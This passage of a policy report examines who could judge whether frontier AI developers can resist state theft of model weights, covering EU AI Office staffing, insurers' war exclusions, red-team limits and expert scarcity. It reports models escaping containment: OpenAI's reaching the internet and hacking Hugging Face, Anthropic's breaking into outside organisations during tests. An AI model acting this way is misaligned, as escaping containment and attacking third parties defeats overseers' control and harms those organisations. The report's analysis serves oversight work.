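Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups. According to Pisonero Hernández, Commissioner Virkkunen said in a June 2026 parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. The office also promotes AI development in Europe, so the larger figure includes people who don't supervise frontier developers.

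Two units do most of that supervision, one for compliance and one for safety. Together they had 71 people at the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had put the evaluation unit at 36. That is presumably the safety unit, which would leave 35 people in compliance. Virkkunen's figure of over 40 is slightly higher, perhaps because some people had left by July or because she included staff on loan.

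The office is also hiring. On 31 July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published the same month, advertises about 40 contract posts in the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. These are probably the same jobs. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

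### What a cybersecurity background covers

Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That would be true even if most were machine-learning engineers and only a minority had worked in security. Cybersecurity also includes cryptographers, auditors, people who find software flaws and people who test how well a model can hack, all of whom can do their jobs well without knowing how state attackers operate. Virkkunen was answering a question prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, so the commissioner may have been thinking mainly of staff who can test models.

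The job notice is more specific and describes ten kinds of technology specialist. One group is "AI Security Specialists", whose possible fields include the security of model weights, auditing, red-teaming and "offensive capability assessment". This is much closer to the required expertise than anything in New York's job listings for the RAISE Act. Someone with those skills could spot a missing control in a developer's report and ask good questions about the rest.

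But the notice doesn't mention experience in intelligence, counterintelligence or tracking state hackers. It lists experience in EU policy, regulatory enforcement, auditing and law as an advantage. "Offensive capability assessment" appears beside "AI-enabled cyber threats", so it may mean measuring how well a model attacks other systems. Some of the 40 or so posts will also go to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. If half go to technology specialists, spread evenly over the ten kinds of specialist, the office will hire about two security specialists.

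Staff members' previous jobs provide a little more evidence. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* named three recruits to the safety unit: Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from Britain's AI Security Institute. None of those employers is an intelligence service or a national cyber agency. Brauner's work at RAND doesn't imply expertise in the scales of attack and defence that RAND produced.

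The office may employ someone with first-hand knowledge of state tradecraft, because three people are a small sample of a unit of about 40 and former intelligence officers often keep quiet about their careers. But nothing in its public recruitment suggests that it has looked for such a person, and a general reference to cybersecurity is weak evidence that it has found one.

### Who can join, and how long it takes

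Applicants for the contract posts must be EU citizens. That excludes most veterans of the NSA and, since Britain left the EU, most veterans of GCHQ. The office can recruit from the intelligence services of EU countries, but it competes with national agencies that need the same people.

Nationality also matters among EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there was probably no fixed rule for balancing the 27 nationalities, only an unspoken political wish for a mix. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a notice for a job in the compliance unit, refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so the preference has at least some official basis. The preference may do little harm when the office is choosing among hundreds of lawyers, but it could rule out the best applicant in a specialism where only a few are qualified.

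Candidates for the contract posts enter a database, and those who match a vacancy may have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Transformer reported that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford held it by the start of enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

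The new contracts run for one year at first and six at most. The salary often isn't competitive, and even when it is, an expert with a permanent job at a national cyber agency would give up a lot of job security to take one. The office also has trouble keeping people, and at least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

Outside groups want a much larger workforce. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article that compares that number with the current team of 36. A staff of 160 would be a little more than double the 71 people in both units. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 in the two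 units.

General supervision is a strong reason to hire more staff, because the office has to read long technical reports from many companies, compare them with what the companies do, and take the worst cases through a legal process. But it could reach 160 staff by hiring more of the same specialists and still have nobody who could say how a Chinese or Russian intelligence service would attack a particular data centre. Reserving three posts for people who have worked against state hackers would probably help more with that than adding another 50 generalists.

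### The Scientific Panel

The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. Recruitment was less restricted than for the office's own staff, because only four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or other countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway. Eleven come from elsewhere, including the United States, Britain and Canada, according to the membership list in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. One of the Americans is Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

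The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas. One was developers' own security, including the theft of model weights, and another was the use of AI in cyberattacks. Applicants also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. An intelligence officer whose best work is classified would have struggled to prove such impact. Most of the people selected work in academia.

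Vincent Lenders, a Swiss engineer, seems to have the career closest to state operations of any member. Applied ML Days' *Vincent Lenders* describes Lenders as the founding director of the Cyber-Defence Campus at armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency, with research interests in cybersecurity, data science and networking. Mario Fritz, another member, works at the German security research centre CISPA, which quotes Fritz on AI's ability to detect intrusions in real time and find vulnerabilities. Both could help the office judge a technical claim about security, but defence research doesn't by itself give them first-hand knowledge of state tradecraft. Someone on the panel may have that knowledge, though the Commission didn't select for it.

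Panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The ban on contracts also excludes testers who work for frontier developers and may know their systems best. Members must follow the EU's rules on classified information, but the call didn't require them to hold a clearance, so a national agency might be unable to brief them.

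Panel membership is also part-time, and the Commission pays members only for particular tasks that the office requests. This arrangement suits a short opinion on whether a developer's security goal is reasonable, but not months of testing at a data centre.

### The first requests

The office's first formal enforcement step was to send developers a "Simple request for information" on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of the models that pose the largest risks had to answer extra questions about their additional duties, which include cybersecurity.

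According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission's questions included requests for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. Asking many companies about the same subject is a sensible use of a small staff. If nine developers describe a separate network for their weights and the tenth doesn't, an official can see that something may be wrong without knowing how state attackers work. But the two units have 71 people, including lawyers, which is only about two for each company.

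The office's second set of questions concerned incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Stan reports that OpenAI's models reached the internet through a zero-day in another company's software. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The office considered the voluntary disclosures insufficient and requested more information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

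The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which models had breached containment, then helped write the office's questions to the companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every such incident, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in their security and risk assessment. The answers could also help in judging protection against theft, because a gap that lets a model reach the internet might also let a spy send its weights out.

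The office still has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The office buys some outside technical help and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission, one recent tender includes work on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, though that is again a test of models.

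Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a legal dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes while a company is still testing it. The Act exempts research. Signatories to the Code have promised to protect their models throughout development, including before release. But if the exemption is broad, the office might struggle to penalise weak security around an unreleased model, which could be the one a state most wants to steal.

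Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Both companies had already disclosed that something had gone wrong. A developer that did not know a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights could honestly answer the August questions by describing defences that had already failed.

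## The case for cyber insurers as judges

Cyber insurers cover some of the costs of computer attacks, so they have a financial reason to learn which defences work and which customers have them. An insurer that believes a developer's exaggerated account of its security may have to pay a claim, while a regulator that makes the same mistake loses no money.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist support this argument with examples from older technologies. A fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick. Later insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute that went on to rate cars for crash safety. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to adapt to AI faster than regulators can. The three have a commercial interest in the idea,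 since Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and Trout has worked for it.

Insurance can also make customers careless, because somebody else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them and refusing cover to those who take poor precautions. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when such measures outweigh the carelessness.

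### How insurers assess a company

A company applying for cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts data, how quickly it fixes known flaws, and whether staff need more than a password to log in. Many insurers also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems and use past claims to estimate the risk. Such a scan might have found the unpatched web server that let CISA's red team into a federal agency, but not the password file inside the agency's network.

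Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this process has done little for security. A company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor login even if some forgotten old accounts lack it. Because checking properly is expensive, most insurers base the price on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its defences saves little or nothing. Some insurers may also avoid keeping detailed records of incidents, because people suing a customer could obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers never discovered the best defences and rewarded companies for adopting them, as the Department of Homeland Security had hoped in 2012 that they would.

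The best evidence in favor of insurers is the spread of multi-factor login, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits to their nervousness about cyber risk. Insurers probably helped, but regulators, including New York's financial regulator, also pushed for it.

Insurers' profits are also evidence that they understand the overall level of cyber risk. According to Trout, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite two huge global attacks that year. But an insurer can price a large group correctly without knowing which of its members are secure. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic and Schwarcz and Wolff blame on insurers' poor understanding of ransomware. Under either explanation, insurers failed to foresee a change in how criminals behaved, and they have much less experience with state attackers.

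### Merck and NotPetya

Insurers have long refused to pay for damage from wars. The drug company Merck's claim over a 2017 cyberattack showed that the traditional wording of war exclusions might not apply to attacks by state hackers.

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program through Merck's network. It infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) puts the losses at over $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software and had total limits of $1.75 billion.

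Most of the insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents, and their consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021 without needing to decide whether Russia was responsible. The judge pointed out that insurers knew some cyberattacks came from states but had not changed their wording. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court agreed that the clause did not apply. By then eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million of cover.

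The remaining insurers reached a confidential settlement in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Many insurers responded to NotPetya by excluding state attacks more clearly rather than learning to price them, and they had begun before the courts ruled. Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023) reports that London insurers' trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, spent more than two years drafting the new clauses it published in November 2021.

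### Excluding state-backed attacks

A state-backed attack exclusion is a clause that frees an insurer from paying for damage done by a government's hackers. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups called syndicates sell insurance, told the syndicates to put such exclusions in cyber policies from 31 March 2023. It feared that one attack could hit a large share of the syndicates' customers at once.

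Lloyd's did not require insurers to exclude every state-backed attack. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts insurers' clauses into types. The strictest exclude all state-backed attacks. Milder ones that Lloyd's still allows exclude attacks that are part of a war or that seriously impair a country.

The strictest model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes any state use of a computer to copy information, which would include stealing model weights. The mildest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, excludes a peacetime operation only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's essential services, security or defence. It might therefore still cover the quiet theft of an unremarkable model. If the stolen model greatly helped a rival's military, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied,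 so the insurer might have no financial interest in the cases that matter most.

The insurer also has to show that a state was responsible. Under the association's 2021 *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, this depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the computers were located, including its intelligence services, blamed another state. But as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons pointed out, governments very rarely do this publicly. Under the 2023 clauses, both sides are to consider any "objectively reasonable" evidence available to them, which may include a government's official finding.

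These exclusions do give insurers a reason to hire people who can recognise a state's hackers. Merck's insurers hired Kroll for that purpose. But insurers need that skill after a loss, to avoid paying the claim, whereas a judge of a developer's defences has to know beforehand whether a state could get through them.

### What an insurer has to lose

The value of testing to an insurer depends on what the policy covers. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a state will steal a developer's weights. If the policy would pay $5 million for investigators and lawyers, the expected cost is $500,000 a year (0.1 × $5 million). An AAL-2 audit starts at twice that price, so the insurer would have little reason to commission one. If the policy excludes state attacks, the expected cost is zero, and the insurer gains nothing financially from knowing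 whether the defences would hold. If the policy would pay $1 billion for the stolen model, the expected cost is $100 million a year, and a long red-team exercise would be well worth the money.

Cyber policies seldom pay for the value of stolen intellectual property, which is hard to estimate, especially when the owner still has its copy. They mostly cover investigations, repairs, lost business and legal claims. A spy who copies a model's weights without disrupting the developer's systems may cause few of those costs, and a developer that never notices the theft will not file a claim.

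Insurers therefore have few claims to learn from. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian spies used a software update to get into American government agencies and companies. It was one of the most important espionage operations of its time, but Trout notes that the losses were largely uninsured.

The small number of frontier developers makes it even harder for insurers to learn from experience. If 2% of an insurer's 10,000 ordinary customers make a claim each year, it has 200 claims a year to study. An insurer of five frontier developers, each with a 10% annual risk of theft, should expect an average of one theft every two years, and it might not hear about it.

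### AI policies and exclusions in 2026

Policies written specially for AI companies could give insurers a better reason to study these risks. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a RAND study that describes several such policies. Munich Re covers a model's false statements, bias and privacy violations, among other problems. AXA XL covers tampering with training data, and Coalition covers some AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. The specialists AIUC and Armilla sell standalone AI policies.

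AIUC tries to make good security a condition of doing business. A small AI company often needs insurance to win large customers, and to get it must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. The auditors who check those safeguards need to understand AI systems, which gives them an advantage over ordinary cyber underwriters. But the cover Hinton describes is mainly for harm from using AI or for legal trouble over how a company built it, and does not expressly include a state's theft of model weights. Trout and colleagues also concede that frontier systems still lack good risk models. Auditors would need accreditation in state tradecraft before their judgments about a developer's resistance to spies meant much.

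Other insurers were moving away from AI risk in 2026. In January, Verisk, which supplies standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions for injury or damage caused by generative AI. In July, Verisk did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley had written a much broader exclusion for policies covering executives and professional mistakes. RAND found that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, so customers may have to go to court to learn whether they have cover.

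In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A month later Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

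Verisk's exclusions apply to harm that AI causes, so they would not stop a developer from claiming for a break-in. But insurers' general caution about AI makes very large policies for developers less likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, says AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 only if the whole industry coordinates.

### The nuclear precedent

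Nuclear insurers also have few accidents to learn from, so they inspect the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that share the risk, is the only insurer covering US nuclear plants' liability to outsiders. Its specialised engineers inspect the plants and make recommendations to the owners. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI.

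The utilities also buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that they own. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. When a utility once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

In the later paper, Trout suggests a law requiring the main AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered only itself. The mutual could draw on its members' AI engineers, and it could inspect strictly without losing customers to a more lenient rival.

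Inspection is the most convincing answer to the shortage of claims, because an inspector can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. But nuclear engineers mostly look for faults and mistakes, whereas inspectors of AI developers would have to anticipate a foreign intelligence service that studies the defences and changes its methods. AI engineers from the member companies would not necessarily know how to do this, so the mutual would have to compete with governments and security firms for people who do.

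The mutual would also need to pay when a state stole a model. Trout's proposals mainly concern developers' liability for harm to others, and Trout acknowledges that liability works badly when nobody can trace the cause of the harm. If a foreign service used a stolen model in secret, the harm would be very hard to trace. A law could require the mutual to make a fixed payment, perhaps into a public fund, whenever someone proved that weights had been stolen, even if nobody could show how the thief had used them. The mutual would still pay nothing for undetected thefts.

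### Government backstops

Private insurers might accept more of this risk if the government promised to pay losses above a certain amount. The United States has such arrangements, called backstops, for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Insurers have asked for a backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear which attacks the government would consider catastrophic or what it would want in return.

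The government could require insurers to cover the first $500 million of losses from theft by a state, and make frontier AI developers accept inspections. The insurers would have a strong reason to judge resistance to state attackers, and could raise a developer's premium without having to prove a violation in court. But the government would bear the largest losses, so it would have its own reason to send in the NSA or CISA. Trout warns that a badly designed government backstop would create severe moral hazard, because developers and insurers could take risks knowing that taxpayers would pay for the worst results.

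## The view that no assessor can certify resistance

Agencies, auditors, regulators and insurers would all have to distinguish developers that can resist a top state attacker from those that can't. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this. They would still doubt it if governments had plenty of well-paid experts, because they question whether a test can prove resistance.

### How far apart the experts are

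RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the measures needed for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details of SL3, such as whether to add or drop a few measures, and much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures are enough to secure a system against every attacker, including OC5, to the claim that "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to an OC5 operation.

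Expertise in state tradecraft is useful in an assessor only if the SL3 measures are too weak to stop state attackers but stronger defences can. If the SL3 measures are enough, an ordinary auditor can confirm that a developer has them. If nothing works, every developer fails, whoever assesses it.

For RAND's estimates of what attackers can do, experts scored each of the 38 attack routes from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores are of little use in judging a developer at SL4.

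RAND was closer to the sceptics' view of the present than to their view of the future. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But it called for research to change this, which would be pointless if no system could ever provide that protection.

Sceptics can also point to organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Chinese hackers acquired one of the NSA's software exploits and used it for at least four years before anyone found out. These cases show that money and expertise are not enough. But an organisation that repels a state attack may never know it, and if it does, it has little reason to announce it, so the known breaches don't prove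 that defence is hopeless.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. This is because calling a system secure is partly a claim about the future, and a system with no known weakness may have one that nobody has found.

Unlike the claim that a system is secure, which a break-in can disprove, the claim that it is insecure cannot be disproved. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. His experience does not refute a warning that somebody will guess the password, because the warning has no deadline.

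Lists of security measures have the same problem. RAND's SL5 list includes eight independent layers of security. If a spy stole the weights from a developer that had all eight, the theft would disprove the claim that eight are enough. To disprove the claim that eight are necessary, someone would have to show that a developer with seven was secure, which is impossible. Evidence can therefore justify adding measures to a list but never removing them. An assessor who follows the list might fail a developer for lacking a measure that would have made no difference.

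Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Because a theft of model weights can go unnoticed, the sceptics' case is stronger for AI developers than for banks, which usually notice missing money.

But Herley's argument also counts against the most extreme sceptics, who claim that no system could ever hinder an OC5 operation. No number of years without a known theft could disprove that claim, so the fact that it hasn't been disproved is no evidence that it is true. The claim that SL3 is enough is easier to disprove, because one known theft from a developer with all the SL3 measures would do so.

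### Why a pass proves less than a fail

If a red team reaches the weights, it proves that the developer was vulnerable, presumably to stronger attackers too. But a failed attempt shows only what one group could not do with its own skills, tools and time. Red teams also obey rules that spies ignore. For example, they won't blackmail an engineer, although extortion is one of the 38 attack routes RAND lists.

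The US military has had trouble interpreting such results. MeriTalk describes a Pentagon report for fiscal 2018, based on more than 100 tests and exercises, which found that red teams sometimes had more difficulty breaking into military systems. But the report warned that foreign attackers were improving too, and that the red teams were still less capable than the best of them. A failed attack could mean that the defences had improved or that the testers had fallen behind the attackers they were imitating.

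### Methods the assessor doesn't know

Testers can use only the methods they know or can invent, and an OC5 team may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by studying how changes to the input affect the output. IBM had found it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it, but researchers outside government and industry didn't discover it until the late 1980s. In the years between, an outside expert could have approved a cipher that the NSA knew how to attack.

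Software flaws can also stay secret for years. RAND cites an earlier study of zero-days that found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider detecting it.

A flaw can escape repeated inspection even if no state is known to have used it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes one in Infineon security chips, which are used in many products, including the YubiKey 5, a popular hardware key of the kind RAND recommends at SL2. An attacker who had the key for a few minutes could record the chip's electromagnetic emissions, work out its secret and make a clone. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, a demanding certification scheme that uses accredited laboratories. Roche, who works at the private security laboratory NinjaLab, still considers it safer to use the keys than to go without.

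An old verdict can quickly become doubtful when new weaknesses are discovered. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses "have always existed", according to the statement, though they are not an immediate threat to the public. Assessors who had approved systems that relied on the affected cryptography presumably did not know about them.

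Most assessors still don't know the details of the encryption flaws. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the flaws. An outside assessor may therefore know less about the encryption protecting a developer's weights than the developer does.

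An assessor can sometimes check for a remedy without knowing the flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone has broken them. An ordinary auditor could check whether a developer had removed the same methods. But this works only after someone who knows about a danger has issued a warning.

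### Certifying something narrower

One reply to the sceptics is to replace the verdict "secure" with a graded claim, such as how much time or money an attacker would need. Herley accepts that a security claim becomes testable if it specifies the conditions and a period of time. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to test, because after any failed attack someone can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A developer could instead claim that ten professionals who had its network plans could not copy the weights within 14 weeks, which a red team could prove wrong.

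Money is a poor basis for grading resistance to states, which can reuse the zero-days they already have. Time is a better basis, though a state may have done years of preparation before the timing begins.

A more useful grade would depend on how much of the defence an attacker has already beaten. RAND warns that defences able to stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with 50. An assessor can allow for this by letting testers start with some of the layers already breached. Suppose a developer with four layers claims that its weights would stay secure if any two failed. Testers could try all six possible pairs. A developer with eight layers that makes the same claim for any three would need 56 tests.

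Ordinary testers can do this work, but someone with state-level knowledge has to decide how many security layers a test should assume are already breached, and whether one method could defeat several layers together.

### Testing again with different teams

A second reply is that confidence can grow as more teams try and fail to break in. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI describes this as normal in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But researchers anywhere can attack a published cipher for decades, while a developer's network changes constantly and only a few teams have permission to attack it. The two companies also found weaknesses in cryptography that had presumably earned trust this way.

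If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular weakness, all five will miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But if finding it requires a method none of them knows, they will all miss it no matter how many times they try.

The Infineon chips show that repeating an evaluation may achieve little. If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the laboratories tended to overlook the same things. A developer would probably learn more from one team with unfamiliar methods than from several more teams with the same training.

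Commercial teams are good at finding forgotten copies of the weights and badly configured servers, and repeated tests will find more of these. But a series of passes provides little evidence about OC4 or OC5 unless at least one team knows how state services work. AI models might eventually reduce the need for that knowledge by finding attacks that no human tester knows, but the developers under assessment control many of the best models.

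### Setting out the argument

A developer could also write out its reasons for believing the weights are safe, with the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Critics could then challenge the assumptions one at a time. This wouldn't prove the developer was secure, but it would show which questions need rare expertise.

| Assumption | What would disprove it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is inside the protected network | Finding a copy elsewhere | An ordinary auditor with full access |
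| Hardware limits outgoing data to the stated rate | Sending data out faster | An ordinary security engineer |
| No employee with access works for a foreign service | Identifying one who does | A counterintelligence specialist, with no guarantee of success |
| No single method defeats several layers | Demonstrating such a method | Someone who knows state attackers' tools, but only for the methods that person knows |

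The last assumption can matter more than all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of eight independent layers, and so about a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of getting through all of them. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has a method that bypasses every layer, the total risk rises to about 5.4%. Adding a ninth layer would barely change that, so the developer should ask its few experts in state tradecraft to look for a weakness that all the layers share.

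Written arguments would also help experts find out why they disagree. RAND's interviewees agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones mattered most. If one expert relies mainly on the data limit and another thinks a spy could get around it, they can design a test of the limit. But an argument can look complete and still omit an attack route that nobody thought of, so this approach doesn't fully answer the sceptics either.

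### What would move a sceptic

The sceptics are right that nobody can honestly certify a developer as unconditionally resistant to OC5. Their case is much weaker against a certificate that states who attacked, with what help and for how long, because such a certificate can distinguish a developer that lost its weights in a week from one that kept them for a year.

A sceptic who thinks that no system could be a significant hurdle should first define "significant". It might mean delaying a top intelligence service by two years, or making most of its attempts fail. Without a definition, the sceptic could dismiss any success by the defenders as too small.

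The best test would be a live-fire exercise of the kind Nevo proposes, run for years if necessary, against a site built to the draft SL5 standard. If the attacking agency repeatedly failed to break in, that would be strong evidence against the sceptic's claim, provided that the agency had not held back its best methods. Even on the SL5 Task Force's timetable, this evidence is probably some years away.

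Evidence from a real operation could be even more persuasive. An intelligence agency might intercept messages showing that a foreign service had spent years trying to steal a model, then given up. The agency would probably keep the messages secret to protect its source, so a sceptic without a clearance would have to take the agency's word for it.

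## How few people know top-tier state tradecraft

Even a certificate modest enough to satisfy a sceptic requires someone who can say how a top intelligence service would attack. The rival candidates for the role of judge mostly accept that few people can, but the number matters. Ten could advise one regulator, while several hundred could staff a small industry of assessors.

### Where the knowledge sits

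Government hackers know the most, because they carry out the operations. Those who have spent years breaking into foreign networks have learned which defences actually slow an intruder down. But secrecy rules often confine them to one part of an operation, and they know their own service's methods much better than a rival's.

Some also track foreign hackers. US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's hacking, has a Cyber National Mission Force of about 2,000 military, civilian and contract staff in 39 teams, according to the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators that the force had deployed people more than 100 times in recent years, to over 30 countries, to hunt for intruders on the hosts' networks (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). These teams can catch a foreign operation while it is still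 running, though only in countries that invite them.

Contractors build tools and run equipment for state hackers, but a contractor may know one tool extremely well without learning where the government used it. China depends on such companies too. Rudd describes its cyber force as supported by "capable and adaptive enablers" in the country's defence, security and technology industries. A 2024 leak of files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government agencies, gave outsiders a rare look at one of them.

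Other companies sell finished break-in tools to governments. The best known is Israel's NSO Group, whose Pegasus software takes over phones. In 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, studied one of NSO's iPhone attacks and judged that it rivalled what only a handful of states had seemed able to build. So some people outside governments have top-tier skill at exploiting software. But these companies' engineers may never see how a customer plans a long campaign, and attacking a phone is very different from attacking an AI data centre.

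Incident responders at threat-intelligence firms investigate break-ins after victims notice them. They see hackers from many countries across many victims, which few government operators do, but only in operations that somebody caught. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds attack had been at work for months when the security firm FireEye exposed them, and FireEye found them because they had also broken into its own systems.

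This skews what responders learn. Suppose a service runs 80 careful operations and 20 careless ones, and victims catch 5% of the careful ones and half of the careless ones. Responders will then study four careful operations and ten careless ones, so more than two-thirds of the operations they see will be careless, compared with a fifth of those the service runs. Mitch and colleagues add that private firms may lack the data to judge how likely a state is to choose one method of stealing weights over another. An industry expert told them that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can find on their own, and too little analysis to guide executives' decisions.

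Former intelligence officers now at AI developers can learn both how spies work and how a frontier model runs, which makes them the best-informed potential assessors. They are also the least independent, because they would be judging their own employer.

### Estimating the number

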